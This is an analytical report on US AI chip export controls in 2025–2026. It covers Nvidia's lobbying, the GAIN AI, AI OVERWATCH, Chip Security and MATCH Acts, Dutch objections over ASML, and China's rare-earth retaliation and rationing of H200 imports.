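By December 4, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. The firm also reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

The $12.58 billion covers cloud business, which can include payments for buildings, electricity and services over several years, so it doesn't measure Nvidia's loss. Some of the delayed projects may go ahead once BIS grants licenses, and Nvidia can sell many of the chips to other customers while demand is strong. A data center operator in Malaysia that borrowed money to serve Chinese customers can't move its building and may suffer much more than Nvidia.

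Nvidia had already started to limit this trade. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November 9, before Huang resigned, the company was requiring cloud partners abroad to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Some Chinese rentals would probably have ended without the rule, so the rule did not cause the whole $12.58 billion disruption.

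### Stakes, lobbying or scandal

The new rule offers little evidence that officials tightened controls because they thought AI had become more important. BIS cited weapons design, cyberattacks and disinformation, mostly the kinds of danger it had cited in 2023, and called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls." It replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout only because an executive order had changed the official term.

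Officials also left in place the January policy, under which they would consider letting one Chinese company buy 100,000 H200s. That is about 130 times the number that triggers the new requirement for a foreign data center. The two policies can be consistent, because renting gave Chinese companies access to Blackwell chips that they could not buy. But if officials had become much more worried about Chinese computing power, they would presumably have reconsidered the H200 policy as well.

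Huang's resignation explains the timing better. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) had predicted a harder policy once he was gone. But *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is 132 pages long. Officials could hardly have written all of it in the four days after he resigned, so they must have prepared much of it while he still ran Nvidia, though they may have been waiting for a chance to issue it.

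Johnson describes the department as "rushing" the rule into place because it skipped the usual public comment period. BIS used the same legal exemption from public comment when it eased the H200 policy in January, so using it here isn't good evidence of an emergency.

A better clue is that BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, but Lutnick's department had not done it. The scandal made that reluctance much harder to defend, especially since Democrats were about to take control of Congress and were already investigating the licenses, as MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip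 exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reported.

Most likely, officials had long wanted to close the rental gap, and the scandal weakened their opponents. That would explain both the length of the rule and its date. It also means the rule is weak evidence of a new willingness to accept losses. Officials acted during a boom, exempted American companies from part of the rule and left much of the cost to foreign data centers.

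If Huang's absence made the rule possible, his return should lead officials to soften it, perhaps by raising the threshold after public comments close on January 19, 2027, or by approving most license applications. If they refuse many of the applications that data centers submit before the February deadline, even with Huang back and Trump supporting him, access to the president will look less important than it did in 2025.

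## Industry lobbying and the response of Congress

Chip companies have argued against the controls from the start, and officials have often gone ahead anyway. In July 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, publicly asked the Biden administration to hold off on further restrictions. Three months later, BIS tightened the rules on chips and chipmaking tools. Companies have had more success in Congress, where they helped stop one bill in 2025 and narrow another in 2026. But Congress has also turned against Nvidia, and by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defense bill.

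### What lobbying reports leave out

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat one of his bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Outsiders can't check how much Nvidia spent on that bill. US law requires companies that lobby federal officials to report their spending every quarter and name the bills and topics they lobbied on, but companies give only one total for all of them. Nvidia may have been lobbying on tariffs, taxes and other export rules in the same months.

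Even if Banks was right, the sum was tiny for Nvidia, which makes $5 million in about ten minutes at the rate of profit it reported for the quarter to October 2026. It sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the same quarter. With that much at stake, Nvidia would have spent far more if more lobbyists could have changed the result, so its lobbying spending is a poor measure of what the Chinese market is worth to it.

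Industry-wide lobbying totals are also easy to inflate by counting the same money twice. A company's report includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income. Trade groups such as SIA and SEMI, which represents toolmakers and their suppliers, also file their own reports. SEMI's members include both American and foreign toolmakers, so its spending doesn't show what American companies want.

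Lobbying reports are least informative about chief executives. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying for the company doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. The company should still count the cost of his lobbying, but that may come to a few hours' pay and a plane ticket. Huang's meetings with Trump before the H20 licenses would add little to that total. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Nvidia's lobbying reports would not show this support, which few companies could buy.

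### Companies on both sides

Nvidia wants to sell to as many customers as possible, but its largest American customers are competing for the same chips. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Microsoft backed the bill publicly, while Amazon's cloud division told Senate staff privately that it supported it. Both companies rent computing power to others and would have had first claim on scarce chips. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, so it both buys from Nvidia and competes with it.

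The cloud companies don't support every control. In February 2025, Microsoft urged the Trump administration to loosen the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited its data centers in many countries. That position is consistent with Microsoft's interests, as is its support for the GAIN AI Act, which would have restricted Nvidia's sales to Microsoft's competitors.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is among the most outspoken corporate supporters of the controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay that the controls could determine whether China matches the United States in powerful AI. That April, the company called for stricter enforcement and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December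 2026 that he did believe computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and buys huge amounts of computing power, so it benefits if the controls work. That is a reason to check its claims, as it is with Nvidia's, but it doesn't make them false, and the smuggling was real.

Each American toolmaker has conflicting interests. It wants to keep selling to China, but it also wants foreign rivals to face the same limits it does. ChinaTalk explains that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. A bill that stopped the foreign companies would help the American ones, but a bill that also banned more American tools would hurt them.

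### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give American companies priority before exporting chips to China and other "countries of concern", according to Spiegelstuff (2025), a blog. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but negotiators removed it in December. Faisal reports that Nvidia had lobbied for its removal with White House backing.

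Nvidia argued at the time that the bill was unnecessary because the company never deprived American customers to serve anyone else. But Huang had said in November that cloud GPUs were sold out. In such a shortage, American buyers would probably want almost any chip Nvidia offered, so the bill would have worked much like a ban on sales to China. In a glut, American buyers would turn the chips down and Nvidia could export them as before.

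The bill would therefore have blocked sales to China mainly when Nvidia had another buyer, so that losing them would cost it least. Nvidia's opposition makes more sense if the company expected Chinese customers to pay more, or wanted to keep Chinese developers on its software for the long term. It may also have disliked having to prove for each sale that no American buyer wanted the chips.

It is unclear how much Nvidia's lobbying contributed to this victory, because the White House also opposed the bill and the president's party controlled both houses of Congress. Nvidia may have persuaded the White House, or it may have been lobbying for something the administration already wanted.

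The victory was also incomplete. The January 2026 rule on the H200 included a condition on American supply similar to the one Nvidia had lobbied against the previous autumn, though it was weaker and BIS could change it without asking Congress.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, six days after BIS published the H200 rule, according to a letter published by American Compass, a conservative think tank. The letter asked Congress to keep the bill in the final defense package. It said the bill would write existing limits on the most advanced chips into law and require that other sales neither strengthen an adversary's military nor reduce American supply.

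By December, the bill had acquired more detail. Faisal describes three main provisions:

- a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips of Blackwell's caliber
- a 30-day period in which Congress could block licenses for other advanced chips
- a measure against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers

The Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because BIS already refuses those sales and Nvidia assumes no data-center computing revenue from China in its forecasts. Nvidia would lose the chance that Trump changes his mind, which has some value but much less than existing sales.

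The 30-day period probably gives Congress only limited power to stop a sale. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has generally been unable to overturn an executive decision without passing a measure that the president can veto. A president who wanted to sell H200s could veto an objection, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress has had a similar right to review large arms sales for decades and has never blocked one that way. The delay and publicity might discourage some sales, especially those to a customer with military ties.

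The same House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, by 42 votes to 0 on March 26. American Compass described the bill as requiring technology that verifies the location of advanced chips. Faisal wrote in December that it would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the difference reflects a change in the bill's text, a company might be able to comply by keeping records of its chips instead of building a tracking system into them. Records are cheaper to introduce than built-in tracking, but easier to falsify.

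Nvidia has already accepted part of the burden the bill would impose. On November 30, it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. If passed, the bill would stop Nvidia from dropping this requirement later and would extend similar duties to its competitors, so the company has less reason to oppose it than it had a year earlier.

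### How the MATCH Act changed

Lobbying is easier to trace in the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, because reporters followed the bill's changes within weeks. It would put the main existing controls on chipmaking tools into law and press allies to adopt them. If they did not do so within 150 days, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign tools that use American technology. ChinaTalk found the House and Senate versions almost identical in substance, though the Senate version put more emphasis on rewarding allies for cooperating.

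Tom's Hardware explains that the bill restricts tools in two independent ways. One is a ban covering every plant in China, whoever owns it, and the other is a restriction that depends on the buyer or plant. The original country-wide ban named immersion DUV lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools. Cryogenic tools etch wafers at very low temperatures, which helps them cut the deep, narrow holes in flash memory chips.

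Lawmakers soon dropped the country-wide ban on cryogenic etching after opposition from industry. TrendForce (2026) cites Reuters reporting from mid-April that the revised bill no longer contained many of the first draft's restrictions. The ban on immersion DUV machines remained. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved the bill 36 to 8, with more opposition than either of the chip bills had met.

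The amendment favored an American company, Lam Research, which makes cryogenic etching tools. The immersion machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. Lawmakers removed a ban that would have cost Lam sales and kept one that would fall on foreign companies. This fits the idea that Congress gives much more weight to a dollar of lost American sales than to a dollar of lost Dutch sales. Tokyo Electron, which has also developed cryogenic tools, benefited too, but perhaps only because its interests happened to match Lam's.

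There is also a good security reason to treat the tools differently. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips, but sees no comparable Chinese replacement for ASML's lithography machines. Banning a tool that China can soon make would cost sales without delaying its chipmakers for long, so lawmakers who cared only about security might have made the same amendment.

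Lawmakers' treatment of a tool that only American companies make and China can't easily replace would help show which of the two explanations is right. Some of KLA's inspection machines may be close to that. If lawmakers were willing to ban such a machine from every Chinese plant, they would be accepting an American loss for a security gain. The etching amendment can't show which explanation is right, because American commercial interests and security favored the same decision.

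### Servicing machines in China

Faisal reports that negotiators later replaced the bill's outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. This change may matter more than the etching amendment.

Chip plants depend on constant maintenance. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese plants to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. The decline may be slower, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for someone else if the foreign companies left, and Chinese suppliers make some of the parts. ChinaTalk expects that plants would have more trouble getting parts than finding people, and says it is unclear whether the bill would stop outside suppliers from delivering replacement lasers for ASML's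 machines.

The effect of the softer text depends on whether BIS would review ASML's applications case by case or with a presumption of denial. The change also gives back to the executive branch a decision the bill was supposed to take away. A president could grant servicing licenses to ASML in return for Dutch cooperation, or to please Beijing during trade talks.

The table shows how the four bills changed, as far as published accounts describe them.

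| Bill | Earlier version | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers first | Dropped from the defense bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Existing chip limits written into law, with conditions on other sales | By December 2026, included an 18-month Blackwell ban, a 30-day review and limits on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Location verification | By December 2026, location tracking or inventory monitoring |
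| MATCH Act | Country-wide bans on immersion DUV and cryogenic etching tools, and a ban on servicing | Etching ban dropped in April 2026, servicing ban later turned into a license requirement |

Lobbying does not explain every concession. Lawmakers often put more into a first draft than they expect to keep, so they have something to concede. If Ricketts and Kim never expected the etching ban to survive, Lam's lobbying achieved very little. Lobbyists also give lawmakers technical information, and an amendment may correct a mistake. The AI OVERWATCH Act seems to have grown tougher while Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world, so Nvidia's money and size were not enough to control the text.

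The record also leaves out bills that members of Congress never introduced because they expected industry to defeat them. This influence could be larger than any visible in amendments.

### Dutch resistance

ASML would bear much of the MATCH Act's cost. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026), an article from a Dutch technology news site, estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, most of what the company expects to sell in China this year. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, with the proposed controls reducing ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

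China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, so if that share held until 2028, JPMorgan's figure would mean losing about half of the Chinese business. Losing 10% of the sales ASML forecasts for 2026 would reduce revenue by about €4.5 billion and gross profit by a little over €2.3 billion. The $9 billion is better read as an upper limit, since ASML could win some licenses and sell some machines elsewhere.

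The Dutch government objects to the bill on principle as well as over its cost. It told Politico in November that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch government had already restricted ASML's exports since 2023, but under Dutch law and after negotiations. The bill would let Washington impose further restrictions if the Dutch declined to do so.

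Dutch ministers have lobbied much more openly than most companies. Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Sjoerdsma was traveling to Washington for two days of talks about the bill. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

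According to 葉, a senior European official said that when the EU raised the bill with the White House, it replied only that Congress was leading it. Even if that is true, the administration could benefit from tighter Dutch controls without having to defend them to the Dutch. ChinaTalk quotes Bessent telling Congress, about another measure on China, that being able to refer matters to lawmakers was "very useful" in negotiations.

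ChinaTalk compares the dispute to one in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to continue the work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. The comparison is imperfect because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch about chip tools for years, and European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply.

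The United States has more power over ASML than it had over the pipeline companies, because ASML's machines contain American parts. But American chipmakers and TSMC need those machines, and no other company makes EUV tools. Cutting ASML off from American technology would soon hurt Nvidia's supply of chips. As the Dutch know, the threat therefore works best if they give in before Washington has to carry it out.

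### The race to attach the bills to the defense bill

Supporters of the three surviving bills chose to pursue them through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. To block any one of the export controls, a president would have to veto the whole defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the July move to include all three as a new escalation in the technology rivalry with China.

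Attaching chip controls to the defense bill also gives opponents a chance to remove them, because a small group of leaders negotiates the final text in private. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate as part of the bill but was dropped in those negotiations, without a separate vote that would have put each lawmaker on record. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt argued for leaving chip controls out again to protect American technology companies and the AI chip industry.

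Politics had changed since 2025, however. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a bipartisan "eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" after the Megaspeed revelations, as many Republicans moved toward tighter controls. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that leaders had needed only his approval to attach the measures to the defense bill.

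Scott then opened the hearing with Huang by saying that there would be a winner in the race "to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He also said that profit would never come before patriotism. Huang planned to tell the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

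Scott's language was stronger than anything BIS wrote in 2022, but the bills he endorsed would require American companies to give up much less than his language suggests. The Blackwell ban covers sales that are already prohibited, Nvidia is already adopting tracking, and foreign toolmakers would bear much of the cost of the MATCH Act. A vote to end the H200 licenses would have been stronger evidence that Congress would sacrifice American revenue, since those sales had just reached billions of dollars a quarter. Even that vote would have sacrificed fairly little revenue in December, after Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips.

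Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, claimed public support for her position, saying she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She is probably right, but nobody in the debate has proposed allowing that. A poll worded her way would find overwhelming support for the controls but show almost nothing about how much people would give up for them. To measure that, pollsters would need to name a specific consequence, such as lost jobs at an American toolmaker or a shortage of magnets at car factories, and see how far support fell. They would also have to explain what an H200 is, since most voters have no reason to know.

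By December 8, Congress had passed none of the three bills. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be left out of the defense bill if lawmakers could not amend the act in time, according to IO+. He still expected enough support for restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Scott was more optimistic but no longer tied the bills to a particular piece of legislation. In an interview on December 7, he said they could be attached to the next legislation Congress passed and the president signed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

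ASML would benefit if the MATCH Act has not become law by early January, when the current Congress ends. The bill would then expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again and take it back through the committees. The 150 days for allies would start only after it passed. In the meantime, ASML could go on selling and servicing machines under Dutch rules, and its Chinese customers would have several more months to stock up on parts.

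## Chinese retaliation and Beijing's refusal to buy

China has pushed back against the controls by withholding materials that American factories need and by refusing chips that Washington allows it to buy. Withholding materials raises the cost of the controls to the United States, while refusing chips lowers it, because a ban costs Nvidia little if Beijing would have blocked the sale anyway.

### The autumn of 2025

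The Affiliates Rule of September 29, 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, effective immediately. BIS had previously applied the restrictions to a listed company and its branches, but not to a "legally distinct" subsidiary, as DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary to place its orders.

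BIS named no new companies, so sellers had to trace who owned their customers. If each of the 787 Chinese organizations on the list at the end of 2023 had five majority-owned subsidiaries, the rule would have restricted almost 4,000 more companies at once.

On October 9, Beijing announced export controls that copied American methods. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of the foreign direct product rule, the 50% ownership test and the rule on foreign goods with controlled content. According to Mayer Brown (2025), China set the threshold for that content at 0.1% of a product's value, far below the usual American 25%. A $1,000 batch of German-made magnets could need Beijing's permission if it contained $1 of the listed Chinese rare earths. CSET's annotated translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025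 No. 61* (2025), notes that the controls covered chip and AI components made outside China.

The part that applied abroad was due to start on December 1, which left more than seven weeks for bargaining. Trump first threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He met Xi in South Korea on October 30, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule took effect on November 10, six weeks after the rule did.

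Fear of losing rare earth supplies explains why Washington suspended the rule so quickly far better than company losses do. Applied Materials expected the rule to cost it only about 2% of a year's sales, and officials had kept earlier tool controls despite warnings of much larger losses. But the deal also covered tariffs and Chinese purchases of American soybeans, so the suspension can't be treated as a trade for rare earths alone.

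Each side gave up only its newest restrictions. China kept its April 2025 license requirement for seven other rare earths, and the United States kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

### Why a magnet shortage hurts more than lost chip sales

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Their most important use is in strong, light magnets for electric motors. These magnets weaken when hot, so manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to prevent this. Both metals are among the seven that China has controlled since April 2025. A carmaker could use weaker magnets, but it would need larger motors, and a few weeks' stock would run out long before it finished redesigning and testing the motors.

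When Nvidia loses a sale, its direct loss is at most the price of the chips, and it can often sell the same supply to someone else. A manufacturer that can't get a part loses the sale of the whole product. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 cars a day, each worth $40,000 and containing $200 of magnets. Without the magnets, the factory loses $40 million of sales a day, its workers have nothing to do, and its other suppliers lose orders. China loses only $200,000 of sales a day by withholding the magnets.

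Carmakers ran short of parts within two months of April 4, 2025, when China began requiring licenses to export rare earth magnets. China's exports of the magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making Explorers at its Chicago plant for a week that month. Suzuki halted production of its Swift car in Japan in late May because of a parts shortage that news reports attributed to the Chinese controls. In early June, the European association of car parts suppliers said that several plants and production lines had closed, and that China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of license applications submitted since April.

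The chip controls did not cause those stoppages. Beijing introduced the April licenses two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and before he restricted the H20. The October controls did follow a US export control, but they caused no comparable stoppages because Beijing suspended them before most of the provisions that applied outside China took effect. Washington therefore gave way in the autumn to a threat that the spring stoppages had made believable.

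Arms makers are also vulnerable because missiles need the same kinds of magnet, and the truce has helped them less. China suspended its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States but kept a ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). For Washington, the deal makes more sense as a way to keep civilian factories open than as a way to protect the armed forces.

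### What happened when the year ran out

Before the suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on November 9, 2026, BIS filed a notice extending the suspension to January 10, 2027. On November 9, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls, also to January 10, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China also extended a pause on measures against 11 American organizations, which Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) linked to trade talks held in September.

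The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no security reason for the delay and does not suggest that Chinese subsidiaries had become less risky. BIS put off considering public comments on the original rule until a later rulemaking. The matching dates are strong evidence that whether the rule applied depended on the trade talks.

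BIS issued its rule on foreign data centers a week later. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. On November 17, China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

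In its next decision on minerals, however, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. The extension, made on November 24, moved the end of the suspension from November 28 to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Without it, the ban would have returned automatically.

China still retaliated during the truce, but with measures that would not close American car factories. In August 2026, it tightened export controls on drones and their parts, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and penalized six American organizations. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) described these steps as a response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies.

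Beijing may have held back in November because it expected to get more from Trump by negotiating. García Herrero thought Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with friendly American officials before the Group of 20 summit in December, according to China Money Network. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Xi had gained more than Trump from their meetings that year. If Xi was doing well under the truce, he had good reason not to end it over one rule, especially since he could threaten to end it again two months later.

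### Chinese limits on Nvidia's chips

While Beijing was using minerals to resist American restrictions, it was also turning down some of the chips it had supposedly won access to. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any "backdoors". Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

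Beijing treated the H200 less harshly but still restricted imports. In July 2026, Chinese officials told several companies they could buy limited numbers to train AI models, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to The Information, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses followed in August. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland, James reported.

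By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters. One person said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what Washington was understood to allow them. In raw processing speed, the 600,000 chips would equal about four million H20s, more than twice the number Bernstein had expected China to buy in 2025.

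The stockpile figure needs some caution. In mid-July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong combined (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). If both accounts are right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived in less than four months, which is possible but fits poorly with Nvidia's modest reported sales. Even a much smaller stockpile could still show that Beijing was holding back a large supply.

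Chinese companies wanted more H200s than they could get. By late October, a seller in mainland China was asking over six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Buyers also obtained small quantities through intermediaries. If customers had preferred Huawei's chips, the price would probably have fallen as supplies reached Hong Kong.

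Beijing's restrictions did not end Chinese demand for Nvidia's other products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complied with American rules. At list prices these would cost over $35 billion, more than Nvidia had expected to earn from the H20 in a year. The orders may not become sales, and Beijing could block these cards too. But if Nvidia delivers even half of them, estimates of forgone revenue based only on the H20 and H200 will greatly overstate what it lost in China.

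### Beijing's reasons for refusing

The Chinese government seems to have rationed the H200 according to what domestic chips could do. It allowed some purchases for training but wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-reliance.

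Companies can switch to Chinese chips more easily for running AI models than for training them, because they can move one service at a time. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in *Global Times*' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), said chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already do much of the work of running models. In June 2026, Huawei and a regional unit of the phone company China Mobile tested a system for running models on Chinese chips on a live network. *Global Times* is state-run and has reason to praise Chinese chips, but even Chen called training the greater challenge.

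If Beijing reserves the easier work for Chinese suppliers, they earn money and find faults in their products without holding back the most advanced Chinese models as much. This policy directly counters Lutnick's plan to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because China buys enough to fill a gap while trying to avoid that dependence.

American policy has also made it look risky to depend on American chips. The United States banned the H20 without warning, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 a few months after deliveries began. "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses," said Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese government trade institute, in the same *Global Times* article. A company that built its business on licensed chips could lose its supply because of an election, a scandal or a trade dispute in the United States. Chen thought existing H20s and H200s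 could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for six to 12 months.

**Security fears** are harder to assess. When the regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking technology in exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require something similar, so the worry has some basis. But nobody has published evidence of a hidden shutdown switch in the H20, and Beijing later let large companies buy the H200 for their most important training work, which would have been reckless if officials believed Washington could shut the chips down. They may have been more worried about government systems than commercial ones, or they may have used security as a pretext to protect Huawei.

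Beijing may also have refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic. Turning it down signaled that Beijing would not concede much for an old chip, and it may have hoped for a better one or for high-bandwidth memory. The offer did improve four months later, when Trump agreed to H200 sales. But Beijing then restricted the H200 too, and when it relaxed those limits in July 2026, it did so for the kind of work that Chinese chips handled worst. That pattern fits a policy of self-reliance better than a bargaining tactic.

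### Two governments blocking the same sale

A licensed chip reaches a Chinese customer only if both governments agree and the customer wants it:

chips sold = the smallest of American licenses, Chinese import approvals and customer demand

Washington's approvals covered as many as a million H200s. If Beijing would admit only 200,000, Washington could have cut its allowance by 80% or doubled it without changing Nvidia's mainland sales.

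The limit that mattered most changed over time:

| Period | American policy | Chinese policy | Nvidia's sales of H20s and H200s to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | H20 banned | No known ban on purchases | Stopped by the American ban |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | H20 licensed, H200 eased in January | H20 purchases discouraged | About $60 million |
| August to October 2026 | H200 licensed | H200 imports rationed | Up to $2.4 billion |
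| From mid-November 2026 | H200 policy unchanged | H200 imports rationed | Halted by Nvidia |

Washington clearly caused the losses in the first period. In the second and third, Beijing's limits probably mattered more, though the 15% payment and the later tariff also made American chips less attractive. Nvidia's decision to stop shipments, for unknown reasons, was the immediate cause of the losses from November.

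Beijing's refusal to buy makes it harder to judge from the controls how much the United States will pay for AI leadership. Sales lost after August 2025 exaggerate the cost Washington chose to impose, because US officials had approved many more chips than China received. The small number delivered also understates how much security Washington was willing to give up.

In exchange for rare earths, Beijing is much more likely to have wanted the suspension of the Affiliates Rule than access to Nvidia's chips, because the suspension immediately restored supplies to many Chinese companies. Beijing could still have demanded the chips and then bought few of them, since permission to buy is useful in an emergency.

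### Where Beijing's influence stopped

China's power over mineral supplies did not force Washington to abandon the core of its export controls. Even when rare earth shortages threatened American factories, the United States never offered to lift its ban on the best AI chips or let ASML sell EUV machines to China. These were the oldest and most damaging controls, so they should have been the first to go if fear of retaliation determined American policy. Beijing may not have pressed hard for either product, because it expected a refusal or preferred to build its own.

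The expected harm from retaliation, R in the earlier formula, depends on how likely it is as well as how much it would hurt:

R = probability of retaliation × harm if it happens

In October 2025, Beijing had already announced its rare earth controls, so Washington had to assume they would take effect unless it made a deal. In November 2026, Beijing had only threatened to retaliate. If officials thought retaliation would cost $20 billion but had a one in four chance of happening, then R, the expected cost, was $5 billion. They could rationally issue a rule on that estimate and still withdraw it if China acted and the full $20 billion became likely.

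The November rule is therefore evidence against the strong claim that Washington avoids anything that might anger Beijing. It doesn't yet show that officials would keep a control during a real shortage. The best evidence on that question is still the Affiliates Rule, which Washington suspended within six weeks. Washington may also have treated the two rules differently because the Affiliates Rule covered a vast range of ordinary goods, while the new rule covers advanced chips, which officials presumably see more benefit in restricting.

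Washington's suspension of the Affiliates Rule and Beijing's suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls both end on January 10, 2027. Beijing's suspension of its gallium ban ends on January 27, and data centers that already serve many Chinese customers have until February 17 to obtain American licenses. Beijing can therefore threaten to cut off minerals while BIS is still deciding how strictly to apply the licensing requirement. Huang is back at Nvidia with Trump's support, so if BIS approves most of the applications, outsiders will struggle to tell whether China or Nvidia persuaded it.

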